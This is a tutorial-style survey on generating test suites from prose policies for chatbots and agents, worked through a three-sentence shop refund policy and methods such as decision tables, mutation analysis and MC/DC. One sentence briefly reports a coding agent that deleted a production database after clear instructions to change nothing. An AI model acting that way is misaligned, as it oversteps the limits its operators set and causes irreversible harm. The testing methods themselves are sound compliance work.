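# Generating test suites from natural language policies with software testing methods

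## Background: policies, test cases and coverage

A natural language policy specifies in ordinary prose how a system must behave. Generating a test suite from a policy means deriving a set of test cases with known right answers from that text. Organisations now give such policies to chatbots and to agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as issuing a payment, and they need to find out whether these systems comply. Software engineers faced a similar problem long ago, because many specifications of conventional programs are also written in prose. They developed methods for choosing tests and for measuring how much of a specification those tests exercise.

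Take an online shop that has put a language model in charge of returns and given it this refund policy:

> Refund an unused item returned within 30 days. Do not refund final-sale items. Refund a defective item in any case.

Someone checking the model by hand might begin with four requests.

| Request | Unused | Within 30 days | Final sale | Defective | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
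| A jacket with its tags on, after ten days | yes | yes | no | no | refund |
| The same jacket after 45 days | yes | no | no | no | no refund |
| Unworn final-sale shoes after five days | yes | yes | yes | no | no refund |
| A kettle that stopped heating in its second week of use | no | yes | no | yes | refund |

Every sentence of the policy decides at least one of these four cases, but the cases can still miss an error. A model that treats the ban on final-sale refunds as absolute answers all four correctly. It would also refuse a customer whose final-sale toaster arrived broken, although the last sentence of the policy entitles that customer to a refund. Four yes-or-no properties give sixteen kinds of request, and the model errs on the four kinds in which the item is both defective and on final sale. Adding a hundred more cases would not reveal the error unless at least one of them was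 of these four kinds.

### Basic terms

In this kind of testing, a policy is a text in ordinary language that states what a system must, may or must not do. Baracaldo (2026) surveys other uses of the word in *From Alignment to Access Control*. Security engineers use it to mean formal access rules, AI researchers often use it to mean broad norms of behaviour, and in reinforcement learning a policy can be the trained model itself. Texts like the refund policy belong to the group Baracaldo calls business compliance and logic, which also includes rules on free flight changes and insurance claims.

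A rule is one indivisible instruction taken from a policy, with its conditions, exceptions and required outcome. Sentences and rules need not match one to one. *Inverting the Shield* (2026), which describes a method for deriving safety tests from policies, splits "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into a rule about drugs and a rule about firearms. A condition is a true-or-false statement about the situation, such as "the item is unused", that a rule depends on. An exception is a rule that overrides another rule when its own conditions hold. In the refund policy, the final-sale ban is an exception to the thirty-day rule, and the rule on defective items is an exception to the ban.

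The system under test is whatever has to comply with the policy, whether a model, an agent, a filter placed in front of a model, or a conventional rule engine. An abstract case consists of a value for every condition and the outcome that the policy requires, for example "used, within 30 days, final sale, defective: refund". A chatbot cannot receive a case in that form, so somebody has to turn it into a written case, which is a request, a conversation or a task, for example "The toaster I bought in your final sale last week sparks when I plug it in. Can I have my money back?"

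A test case is valid if it tests the rule it is meant to test and has the right expected outcome. If the message describes the toaster as only "a bit slow", the toaster may no longer count as defective, and the expected outcome "refund" could be disputed even though the abstract case is sound.

An oracle is whatever decides whether the system's response is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Their definition allows for oracles that can judge only some inputs, or that give a probability instead of a definite verdict. For the shop, the oracle might be a person reading the reply, a script that checks the order database for a refund, or a second language model.

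A coverage criterion lists the things a test suite must exercise, so that a tester can calculate the share it does exercise. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, defines a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) = r, which assigns a number r between 0 and 1 to a program p, a specification s and a test set t. A tester can use r as a measurement, or stop testing once it reaches a threshold. The paper's definition of specification-based criteria does not require a formal specification, so the specification can be written in prose.

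A coverage score means little unless the criterion is stated. If each sentence of the refund policy must decide at least one case, the four requests in the table cover three out of three sentences. If every two conditions must hold together in at least one case, the requests cover four out of six pairs, because no case has an item that is both unused and defective, or both defective and on final sale.

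In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for criteria that would guarantee a program was correct if it passed a test set that satisfied them. They called a criterion valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements, and they settled for practical approximations.

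### Four things that can be wrong

A misleading test result may come from an error in the policy text, its formal encoding, the system or the judge. Each source of error needs a different kind of test.

In *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, Ostrand and Balcer (1988) described prose specifications as often incomplete, ambiguous or self-contradictory. They observed that a tester who tries to give such a text more structure often has to ask its writer what a sentence means, and they counted these questions as a form of testing. A tester would have several such questions about the refund policy. It gives no instruction for the jacket after 45 days, so the "no refund" in the table is based on the assumption that the shop refuses whatever it has not granted. It is also unclear whether "in any case" covers a defect that appears after six years. The shop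 has to settle these points, because running the model cannot.

Many methods then translate the text into logic or code so that a computer can work out the expected outcomes. This translation can introduce errors even when the text is correct. For example, encoding the last rule as "defective and returned within 30 days" changes the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for the translation. Every relevant requirement must appear in the formal version, which the paper calls coverage (in a narrower sense than above), and every formal rule must have a requirement that justifies it, which it calls faithfulness. As a check, a back-translator that sees only the formal rule and its clause number turns the rule back into prose, which is compared with the original requirement. Even so, a wrong assumption about the recorded facts can produce a rule that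 never matches anything and never raises an error.

Reading the encoding is a weak safeguard against errors in it. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes small programs that check an agent's steps against a policy, including one that checks the refund on a cancelled order. The paper acknowledges that inspecting these programs takes expertise and is especially hard when the policy has many rules, and it uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to help.

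Testing usually targets the system itself. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists eight ways an implementation can depart from the intended rules. The implementation can add, drop, replace or negate a condition, treat a condition as always true or as always false, reverse a decision, or omit a rule. The model that refused to refund the broken toaster added the condition that defective items must not have been on final sale.

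The judge can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and they note that in general an oracle cannot be both. Testing a judge requires responses whose correctness people have already established. Agreement between two automated components is a weaker check than it may appear. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares its formal rules with the verdicts of a language-model judge, but the same underlying model translates the policies and acts as the judge, so the rules and verdicts may reflect the same misreading.

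An error in the encoding can also hide the same error in the chatbot. If both ignore the exception for defective items, the expected outcome for the toaster is a refusal, the chatbot refuses, and the test passes.

### Three families of methods, and a newer practice

Specification-based testing derives cases from a system's intended behaviour rather than its code. Ostrand and Balcer write that testers have divided inputs into classes and tried a member of each since the earliest days of computing, but without a systematic way of doing it. Their category-partition method provides one. The tester marks the phrases in a specification that describe characteristics of the input, splits each characteristic into distinct choices, and rules out combinations that make no sense. A program lists the remaining combinations, called test frames, and the tester fills them in with concrete values, much as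 an abstract case becomes a written one. The number of frames grows fast. Their example, a simple command for finding text in a file, has seven characteristics and 1,944 frames before any constraints. Other criteria in the family need fewer cases. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for example, requires only cases in which each condition changes the outcome by itself.

Combinatorial interaction testing, which comes from the statistical design of experiments, builds test cases from combinations of factors. Mandl (1985), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares*, used it to test compilers for the programming language Ada. His test had four factors with four values each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Arranging the values in a Greco-Latin square reduced these to 16 tests in which every pair of values from two different factors appears exactly once. The case for leaving out the other 240 rests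 on empirical data, cited by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei in *Combinatorial Testing*, which suggest that interactions among relatively few parameters cause nearly all software failures. Current tools mostly use covering arrays, which require each pair to appear at least once rather than exactly once and can therefore handle factors with different numbers of values.

Mutation analysis evaluates the test suite itself. Richard Lipton proposed it in a student paper in 1971, and the first major publications followed at the end of the decade. The tester creates a mutant, which is a copy of the program with a small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on it. The suite kills the mutant if at least one test case produces a different output than it does on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. A policy mutant is a copy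 of a policy with a small deliberate fault. The four requests in the table would not kill the mutant in which the final-sale ban overrides everything else.

Many developers now save time by using an LLM-written test set, an evaluation set whose cases a large language model writes from a policy or a description. In the simplest form, the developer pastes in the policy and asks for two hundred customer messages. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline for agents that call tools. The pipeline extracts rules from the agent's policy document, enumerates combinations of them, has a language model fill a synthetic database, and produces requests that push the agent to break the chosen rules while the expected response still complies. LLM-written test sets can therefore overlap with the older methods, since this pipeline enumerates rule combinations systematically before it writes anything.

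### What carries over from access control

Access control governs which users may do what with which resources, and its testing literature is the closest precedent for testing prose policies. Access control rules also have the form "if these conditions hold, then this decision", often as a series of grants that ends with "else deny". Legal prose can take this form. Hu and colleagues turn a passage on minors' consent to health care into a Boolean expression with six variables and use it to generate test cases for both decisions. They say the method works for any formally specified system whose rules fit the required logical form.

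Policy testing also shares the main difficulty of software testing. Confirming that the right people get access takes roughly one test per grant condition. Showing that nobody else gets access is much harder, because 50 yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations.

Access rules normally have no order of priority, so Hu and colleagues treat two rules with opposite decisions as a conflict that somebody must repair. In prose policies, exceptions work by overriding other rules, and "in any case" is an ordinary way to express this. A tester who borrows access-control methods therefore has to make the order of priority explicit first. The automated system in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) turns prose into executable access rules with positive and negative tests, but its test generation still has trouble with nested or compound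 conditions and with time-based ones. The three-sentence refund policy contains both kinds of condition.

The larger difference is in the system under test. A rule engine receives values that are already determined and always returns the same decision for the same values, so one run per case is enough. Baracaldo calls this hard enforcement. Soft enforcement relies on a machine-learning model and comes with no guarantee. She uses the name "Pretty Please" enforcement for the common practice of writing the rules into a prompt and asking the model to follow them. Her example of how this can fail is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

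The model may grant a toaster refund on one run and refuse the same request on the next, so a single pass doesn't show that a test will pass every time. Users can also word each abstract case in countless ways, and a model may handle one wording and fail on another. The model has to decide what "unused" and "defective" mean, whereas an engine would receive each as a yes or no. Some policies are vaguer still. Baracaldo considers a rule against sycophancy, or habitually flattering or agreeing with the user, inherently fuzzy and regards soft enforcement as the best available at present.

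### CheckList and its successors

CheckList is the best-known early attempt to apply software testing to language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a form of behavioural, or black-box, testing, in which the tester compares inputs with outputs and ignores how the model works inside. CheckList organises tests in a matrix whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a complaint must not make the model judge it friendlier. Testers can produce many examples for each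 test by filling in the blanks in a template.

On simple sentences like "The food is not poor", Google's commercial service for classifying sentiment failed 54.2% of the time and Amazon's 29.4%. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, the commercial services almost always failed. Those models are long obsolete, but their results still show that ordinary accuracy scores can miss basic failures. BERT, a research model of the time, was 91.5% accurate on the negated sentences of a standard dataset but failed simple negation tests.

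Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a user study in which 18 people spent two hours testing a model. Participants with the capability list and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 5.8 tests and 2.2 bugs for those with neither. Participants with only the list achieved most of the gain in bugs found. The figures are rough because each group had only six people.

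However, that list consisted of general language skills unconnected to what a particular application must do, which Ribeiro came to see as a weakness. In *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, he and Lundberg called it "a terrible assumption" that developers already know their use cases. A successor tool, AdaTest, used the language model GPT-3 to propose more inputs around each bug, and a person chose among them. For generated text, where many answers are acceptable, Ribeiro and Lundberg recommend testing properties of the output, such as whether a shortened email keeps all the important information. They let a language model judge these properties, provided it is almost always right when it reports a violation. In their demonstration, an email assistant had to decline 60 messages politely and failed on 53.3% of them, mostly because it wrote no reply.

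A written policy fills part of the gap that Ribeiro and Lundberg identified, because it lists situations and outcomes that matter for one application. *Inverting the Shield* translates safety policies into first-order logic and links each test to its formal rule, so a tester can find the rules that have no test yet.

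## Turning the policy text into testable rules

To derive test cases from a policy, a tester needs a version of it that gives exactly one outcome for every situation it covers. The tester has to find the sentences that impose duties, split them into rules, list the conditions and exceptions, decide which rule takes precedence when two apply, and mark the words that are too vague to give a yes-or-no answer. Language models can now do much of this work, but their mistakes are serious because every later stage relies on the extracted rules being correct.

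### From sentences to rules

Policy documents mix instructions with definitions, background and boilerplate. A simple program can find many of the instructions by searching for words such as "must", "may" and "do not", but it would miss the duty in a sentence like "Final-sale items are yours to keep." *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which extracts condition-and-action rules from instructional documents, has a separate step for each common failure. Four steps use a language model to deal with missed duties, rules that combine several duties, rules that nobody could judge, and rules that repeat or contradict one another. An ordinary program then looks for rules with no basis in the text and for text that no rule covers.

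The refund policy has three rules, which depend on four conditions:

- D: the item is defective.
- W: the customer returns it within 30 days.
- U: the item is unused.
- F: the shop sold it as a final-sale item.

Each condition needs a definition as well as a letter. The policy doesn't say whether the 30 days in W start at purchase or at delivery. A customer who returns a jacket 32 days after paying for it and 28 days after receiving it gets a refund only if the count starts at delivery. *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, Amazon Web Services' guide to a service described below, uses "within 30 days of purchase" in its example of a clear refund rule.

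### Which rule wins

Taken separately, the three rules are: if W and U, refund; if F, do not refund; if D, refund. If all three have equal force, they settle only eight of the sixteen kinds of request. For five kinds, the rules require both a refund and a refusal. Four of these involve a defective final-sale item, and the fifth involves an intact final-sale item returned unused and on time. No rule applies to the other three kinds, where the item is neither defective nor on final sale but is returned used, late or both.

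An order of priority removes the conflicts. The final-sale ban overrides the thirty-day rule, and "in any case" lets the rule on defective items override the ban. The assumption that the shop refuses whatever it has not granted fills the gaps. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the policy becomes

refund = D ∨ (W ∧ U ∧ ¬F)

Now suppose the last sentence read only "Refund a defective item." A reader could still let it override the ban, but could just as well take the ban to cover every item, defective or not. The second reading is

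refund = ¬F ∧ (D ∨ (W ∧ U))

The two formulas disagree on four of the sixteen cases, namely those with D and F both true.

| Kind of item | Cases | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, final sale | 4 | refund | no refund |
| Defective, not final sale | 4 | refund | refund |
| Intact, not final sale, unused and on time | 1 | refund | refund |
| All others | 7 | no refund | no refund |

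The encoding language can also determine which reading the rules follow without anyone noticing. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) translates requirements documents into a NIST standard for access rules in which a prohibition always overrides a permission. Translating the refund policy into such a language sentence by sentence would produce the second reading, even with "in any case" in the text. To get the first, the translator would have to narrow the ban to items that are final sale and not defective.

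In longer documents, exceptions may be pages away from the rules they limit. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports five extraction runs over a 90-paragraph loan policy whose exceptions are in an annex. All five runs found every rule that directly cites an exception and linked it to the same exception. They also produced 28 further links. Many of these were valid, some because one paragraph referred to another that cited an exception.

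### Policy→Tests

In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) describe Policy→Tests, a pipeline that uses language models to turn policy documents into machine-readable rules. They ran it on parts of the EU AI Act, NIST's AI risk management framework, the US health privacy rule under HIPAA, and Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard.

Each rule becomes a record with fixed fields. The second sentence of the refund policy might look like this:

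| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard (the harm to prevent) | The shop pays for returns that its terms exclude |
| Scope (who acts, on what data, in what context) | Returns assistant; order data; refund requests |
| Conditions | The item was a final-sale item |
| Exceptions | The item is defective |
| Requirement | Do not issue a refund |
| Evidence | Empty, because the sentence names no document or log |
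| Source | Refund policy, sentence 2 |

The record also has fields for severity and for whether the rule is testable. The exception in this example comes from the third sentence, so a model given only the second would leave that field blank. Datla and colleagues also found that single sentences in their documents gave incomplete rules, while overlapping windows of text gave duplicates, so they settled on whole paragraphs.

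After extraction, a program checks the format of each record. A language model then checks for missing hazards, empty scopes, evidence that nobody could verify, and requirements that conflict with their own exceptions. If it finds a problem, another model call fixes the record with the smallest possible edit and keeps its link to the source. Three optional checks can follow. The first requires each rule to have suitable entries for evidence and can restrict the sources to trusted ones. The second rewords the source clause slightly to see whether the extracted rule changes. The third rewrites the rules as logical constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. The solver flags rules with overlapping scopes that both require and forbid the same thing. It could find the conflict over the defective final-sale toaster, but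 somebody would still have to decide which rule takes precedence. Finally, the pipeline merges rules that look like duplicates. A tester should review these merges, because two rules that differ by a single exception can look almost the same.

To measure the pipeline's quality, two people independently annotated each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The pipeline produced at least one rule for 55% of the relevant passages in the EU AI Act and for 71% to 76% of those in the other three documents. The contents of the rules' fields matched the human version less well, with an average similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues write that the rules closely match strong human baselines, but these results support that claim much better for identifying relevant passages than for filling in the fields, which testers need.

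The repair step helped only a little. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the average similarity of the fields from 0.36 to 0.39, but the similarity of the conditions fell from 0.44 to 0.43. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the share of passages with a rule fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Exceptions scored above 0.9 with GPT-5-mini, possibly because most clauses have none and two empty fields count as a match.

An extracted rule can be correct even if it differs from one annotator's version. Habib and colleagues had a newer model extract access rules from 714 sentences, and its output was identical to the reference annotation for 44.5% of them. When they compared the output with the original sentences, without knowing which system had produced it, they judged 95.7% faithful, although only 77.0% were free of even minor problems. This effect probably explains only part of the low scores reported by Datla and colleagues,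 because similarity scores like theirs should already allow for differences in wording.

### Yes/no questions joined by a formula

A Policy→Tests record stores its conditions and exceptions as phrases, so somebody still has to combine them into a formula before a program can compute outcomes. *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos, 2021) instead splits a policy into questions and a logical expression that combines the answers. With expressions written by hand, this method had an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.44 for a model that judged compliance from the text in one step.

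*Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) describes Logical Decomposition for Policy Compliance, a method that uses a language model to turn policy text into a logical formula. Given a few worked examples, the model writes yes/no questions such as "Is the item defective?" and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary code then evaluates the formula, so the same answers always lead to the same outcome.

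The method also handles missing facts by allowing a third value, maybe, in the order false < maybe < true. "And" takes the lowest of its values, "or" takes the highest, and the negation of maybe is maybe. For example, a customer bought shoes last week, has not worn them and reports no defect, so W and U are true and D is false. If nobody has mentioned whether the shoes were on final sale, the refund formula is maybe, and the right response is to ask. If the customer reports a defect, the formula is true whatever the other answers are. A suite can therefore include cases where the correct response is to ask a question.

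Erwin and colleagues compared the formulas with 193 annotated examples. When the model Llama 3 70B was given the right questions, about 92% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the reference. When the models also had to write the questions, the best of them reached only 40% to 45%. These were open models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far stronger. The drop may also be partly due to the measure, since a model can divide a policy sensibly but differently from the annotators. Even so, it suggests that choosing which conditions to ask about is harder than combining them into a formula.

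Agreement between repeated extractions is weak evidence that they are correct. Erwin and colleagues sampled three formulas for each item. All three were equivalent for 97.5% of the items the system went on to answer correctly, and also for 87.4% of those it got wrong. In the loan study, 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This shows that the extraction is stable, but a model can repeat the same misreading in all five runs.

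The reference answers were also open to dispute. Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 of the system's errors and considered 36% of them borderline, often because the reference answer relied on an assumption that the text didn't support. In several items about a tax exemption for goods sold to charity, the reference answer assumed that the user was selling to a charity, while the system asked whether they were.

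### Words that resist true or false

If the last sentence lacked "in any case", a tester could write down both readings and ask the shop to choose. Vague wording can't be reduced to a short list of readings. If the shop replaced "within 30 days" with "within a reasonable time", ten days would surely be reasonable and three years surely would not, but no particular day would mark the boundary. *interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a soft rule and treats such rules as harder to check than deterministic ones.

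One remedy is to replace yes and no with graded values. The shop could distinguish items that work fully, have a cosmetic flaw, work badly or do not work at all. It might then refuse the first two as not defective, refund items that do not work at all, and leave items that work badly undecided. The tester draws ordinary cases from the decided levels and either accepts both outcomes for the undecided level or leaves it out of the score. The values can also be numbers between 0 and 1, and the lowest-and-highest method above works for them too. But a refund must be either approved or refused, so somebody must still choose a threshold.

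Agreeing on examples is often easier than agreeing on a scale. Staff can rule on twenty returned items, and their rulings become the working definition of "defective". Similarly, the improved description of "full-time" in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists phrases that count as full-time, such as working 40 or more hours a week. Examples settle similar cases but give little guidance on others, so the staff should include some borderline items.

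Sometimes the tester has to send the text back to its author. AWS gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a rule too vague to extract. A tester cannot derive an expected outcome from that sentence because the shop has not decided on one. If the shop wants to keep its discretion, the author could add a testable rule, such as one requiring the assistant to pass these requests to a member of staff.

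The share of rules that allow an objective pass or fail depends heavily on the document. In Policy→Tests, a language model judged each rule and accepted 86% of those from the health privacy text but only 33% of those from the EU AI Act. Many duties, however clearly worded, concern records or configurations that a conversation can't reveal. Only 45 of the 385 distinct rules from the four documents could be tested by looking at a system's inputs and outputs.

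AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a process that automatically rewrites the descriptions of conditions to make ambiguous translations less common. More consistent translations are useful, but they may still consistently differ from what the policy's author meant, and only the author can check whether they do.

### Links from cases back to sentences

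Each rule should include the identifier of its source sentence, and each test case should include the identifiers of the rules that determine its outcome. If the shop shortens the return period from 30 days to 14, a tester can then follow the links from the policy's first sentence to condition W, and from W to the cases that depend on it. The four requests in the opening table keep their outcomes, but the tester will notice that none of them involves a return between day 15 and day 30, where the old and new policies differ.

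Each test case needs a link to every policy sentence whose revision could change its outcome. The refusal for the unworn final-sale shoes comes from the second sentence, but a change to the exception in the third could turn it into a refund, so that case needs links to both.

Such links also make errors easier to correct. In Habib and colleagues' system, each element of the finished encoding lists its source sentences. If a reviewer corrects one misread sentence, a program that doesn't use a language model rebuilds the encoding in seconds.

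Following the links from sentences to rules also shows which sentences produced no rule. Amazon introduced such links in February 2026, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). The service divides the source document into numbered statements, lists the rules based on each, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. The people who wrote the policy can check this list without reading any logic, but it can't help them with a rule that the shop never wrote down.

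### Checking the rules before testing the system

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a policy into logical rules and use them to check a chatbot's answers. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends testing the rules in two stages before anyone relies on them.

In the first stage, the service generates scenarios directly from the rules and shows the most suspicious ones first. A scenario is a set of values that the rules allow, and a person who knows the subject confirms or rejects it. If the encoding of the refund policy followed the second reading, one scenario could be "defective, final sale, no refund". The shop's manager would reject it and explain why, and the service would propose a change to the rules. Because the scenario is a list of values, a misunderstood customer message cannot have caused the problem.

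The second stage uses questions and answers in ordinary language. The tester might enter "My final-sale toaster sparks when I plug it in. Can I have my money back?" with the answer "Yes", and expect the verdict "valid". If the rules have passed the first stage and this test fails, the message was probably translated incorrectly, perhaps because the description of "defective" doesn't cover sparks.

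Unsettled priorities lead to a separate verdict, "impossible", which means that either the facts contradict each other or the rules do. The three refund rules would produce this verdict for the toaster if they had no order of priority.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presented the method behind the service and reported a soundness above 99%. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines soundness as the share of all verdicts that are not wrongful approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. They ran 563 question-and-answer examples three times each, which gave 1,689 verdicts. Ten were wrongful approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. But only 179 of the verdicts were approvals, so about one approval in eighteen was wrong, and the system recognised only 14.9% of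 the correct answers.

An and colleagues accept the low recognition rate because a wrongful approval does more harm in a regulated business than a referral to a human. The figures are only indirect evidence for test generation because they combine errors in the rules with errors in translating each answer, and only errors in the rules would affect a test suite derived from them.

Their case study of an airline's refund policy is closer to the shop's problem. The policy first denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation did not connect the two sections and produced two contradictory rules, which the verdict "impossible" revealed. A person had to settle other questions, such as whether a five-hour delay entitles passengers to a refund even if they travelled.

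After several hours of human revision, soundness on 62 tests rose from 96.8% to 100%, and the share of correct answers recognised rose from 25% to 45.5%. The gain in soundness reflects two fewer wrongful approvals. The revisers had run some of the tests while they worked, so only about a third tested the revised rules on new cases.

Habib and colleagues check their rules by translating them back into English and having a language model compare the result with the source sentence. Together with a few simple automatic checks, this sent about 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%) to a human reviewer, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. But the comparison covers one rule at a time, so all three refund rules could pass it even if the formula that combines them gives the final-sale ban the wrong priority. Generated scenarios can reveal that mistake because they apply all the rules together.

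In *interwhen*, machine-checked proofs can show that each checking program matches a formal specification, so a reviewer needs to inspect only the specification. A person must still judge whether the specification matches the policy text.

Another AWS workflow automatically revises the rules until they pass the user's tests. This saves effort if the tests are right, but if whoever wrote them misread the policy, the revised rules will contain the same mistake.

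### How an extraction error spreads

Datla and colleagues list dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall" among the recurrent failures of their pipeline. In the system of Habib and colleagues, four of the 31 faulty sentences had lost a condition. Such an error can look harmless. Suppose the extraction drops the deadline from the refund policy and returns

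refund = D ∨ (U ∧ ¬F)

This formula omits the return deadline, but it gives the wrong result for only one of the sixteen cases, an intact, unused, regular-price item returned late. With three conditions left, the tester has only eight cases to cover, and a suite can reach complete coverage without deliberately varying the return date. If a customer message happens to mention a jacket returned after 45 days, the expected result is still a refund, so the chatbot fails the test for correctly refusing one. Policy mutants made from this formula cannot expose the gap either, because it contains no deadline to alter.

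An encoding based on the second reading, which gets the priority wrong, still keeps all four conditions and produces the right sixteen cases to run, but four of them have the wrong expected outcome. A chatbot that follows the shop's actual policy fails those four, while one that refuses every final-sale refund passes all sixteen.

Links to the source text would not reveal either error on their own. Every sentence still has a rule, including the first, whose rule is missing the deadline, so a list of sentences without rules would be empty.

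## Choosing cases from the logic of conditions and exceptions

A formula for the policy gives the required outcome of every case, but a tester still has to choose which cases to run. A tester can run all sixteen kinds of request for the refund policy, but it isn't feasible to run every case for a policy with dozens of conditions. Specification-based techniques select a small subset of the possible cases and differ in what they guarantee about it.

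### Equivalence classes

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the tester expects the system to treat alike. The refund policy makes no distinction between a jacket returned on day 3 and one returned on day 12, so one of them can stand for both. This assumes, as Ostrand and Balcer state, that any member of a class will expose an error as well as any other. Testing one case per class covers every class the tester has defined, but the system may group inputs differently. For example, a model that is stricter about electronics than about clothing would pass a suite that only tests jackets.

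In the category-partition method, the tester can base the classes on experience of likely errors as well as on the specification. The shop's tester might add clearance items as a class, because a model could mistake them for final-sale items. Each added class multiplies the number of combinations, so the tester also needs ways to reduce them. For a command that finds text in a file, Ostrand and Balcer began with 1,944 combinations. Ruling out contradictory ones, such as an empty search pattern that contains blanks, left 678. They then marked values that cause the same error regardless of the other values, such as a missing file, and kept one case for each, which left 125. Finally, they marked three unusual or redundant values as needing only one case each, which left 40.

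The first reduction is safe because it removes only impossible inputs. The other two rely on the tester's judgement that a value has the same effect in every combination. An order number that doesn't exist can probably be marked this way. "Final sale" should not be, because its single test case would almost certainly involve an intact item, and the suite would lose the case of the broken toaster.

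Ostrand and Balcer tried the method on 91 procedures of a version-control system and produced 1,022 test cases, which exposed 39 bugs. A separate team then tested the same system and found 19 more implementation faults, so the method had found about two thirds of the faults known by the end.

### Boundary values

Errors often occur where one class ends and the next begins. For "within 30 days", the boundary values are day 30, which still qualifies for a refund, and day 31, which does not. If the system applies a single cutoff, passing both cases shows that the cutoff matches the policy. A system with a wrong cutoff of two or six weeks would still pass cases on day 10 and day 45.

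A language model might not apply the same cutoff in every case. It could handle days 30 and 31 correctly and still miscount when a return period runs through February. A failure on day 31 is also harder to interpret than one on day 90, because the model may have ignored the limit or only miscounted. A second test case far from the limit would show which happened.

Boundary cases work only if the written request keeps the exact numbers. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building compliance tests for agents, has a language model write each task with named entities and exact quantities, and stores the values of the relevant variables with the text.

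### Decision tables and cause-effect graphs

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome each requires. A dash means the condition doesn't affect the outcome. The refund policy fits into five rows.

| Defective | Final sale | Within 30 days | Unused | Outcome | Kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | – | – | – | refund | 8 |
| no | yes | – | – | no refund | 4 |
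| no | no | yes | yes | refund | 1 |
| no | no | yes | no | no refund | 1 |
| no | no | no | – | no refund | 2 |

The last column adds up to sixteen and no two rows overlap, so the table has neither gaps nor conflicts. This is the table's main guarantee, and it applies to the policy rather than the system being tested. Running one case per row also ensures that every row decides at least one case. But the first row stands for eight kinds of request, so a single request about an ordinary broken kettle covers the row and leaves the other seven kinds untested.

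A cause-effect graph is a network that shows the same logic. Nodes for the conditions connect through "and", "or" and "not" to a node for the outcome. The tester works backwards from the outcome to find combinations of conditions that produce it. Ostrand and Balcer considered these graphs hard to use in practice. Large graphs need intermediate nodes that are not obvious, and a change to the specification can force the tester to redraw much of the graph.

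*CiRA* (2023) describes a tool that automatically labels the causes and effects in a single sentence, builds a graph from them and derives a minimal set of test cases. When either of two causes is enough for an effect, the tool produces three cases, one for each cause alone and one for neither. It omits the case in which both causes hold, because the first two cases already show that each cause produces the effect. Omitting it is safe only if the causes do not interfere with each other in the system. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (2022), covers sentences that do not specify what happens when a condition is not met. For example, "Refund an unused item returned within 30 days" does not specify what happens to a used item, so the tool lets the user choose an interpretation and shows the matching tests.

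### MC/DC

Modified condition/decision coverage comes from aviation, where safety guidelines require it for the most critical software. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, gave an early account of it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, list its four requirements:

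- The tests use every entry and exit point of the program.
- Every decision takes every possible outcome.
- Every condition in a decision takes every possible value.
- Every condition independently affects the outcome of its decision.

The first requirement has no counterpart in a policy formula. The fourth does most of the work. Lee (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, defines it through independence pairs. For a formula F and its i-th condition, two cases x and y form an independence pair if

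- xᵢ ≠ yᵢ,
- xⱼ = yⱼ for every other condition j, and
- F(x) ≠ F(y).

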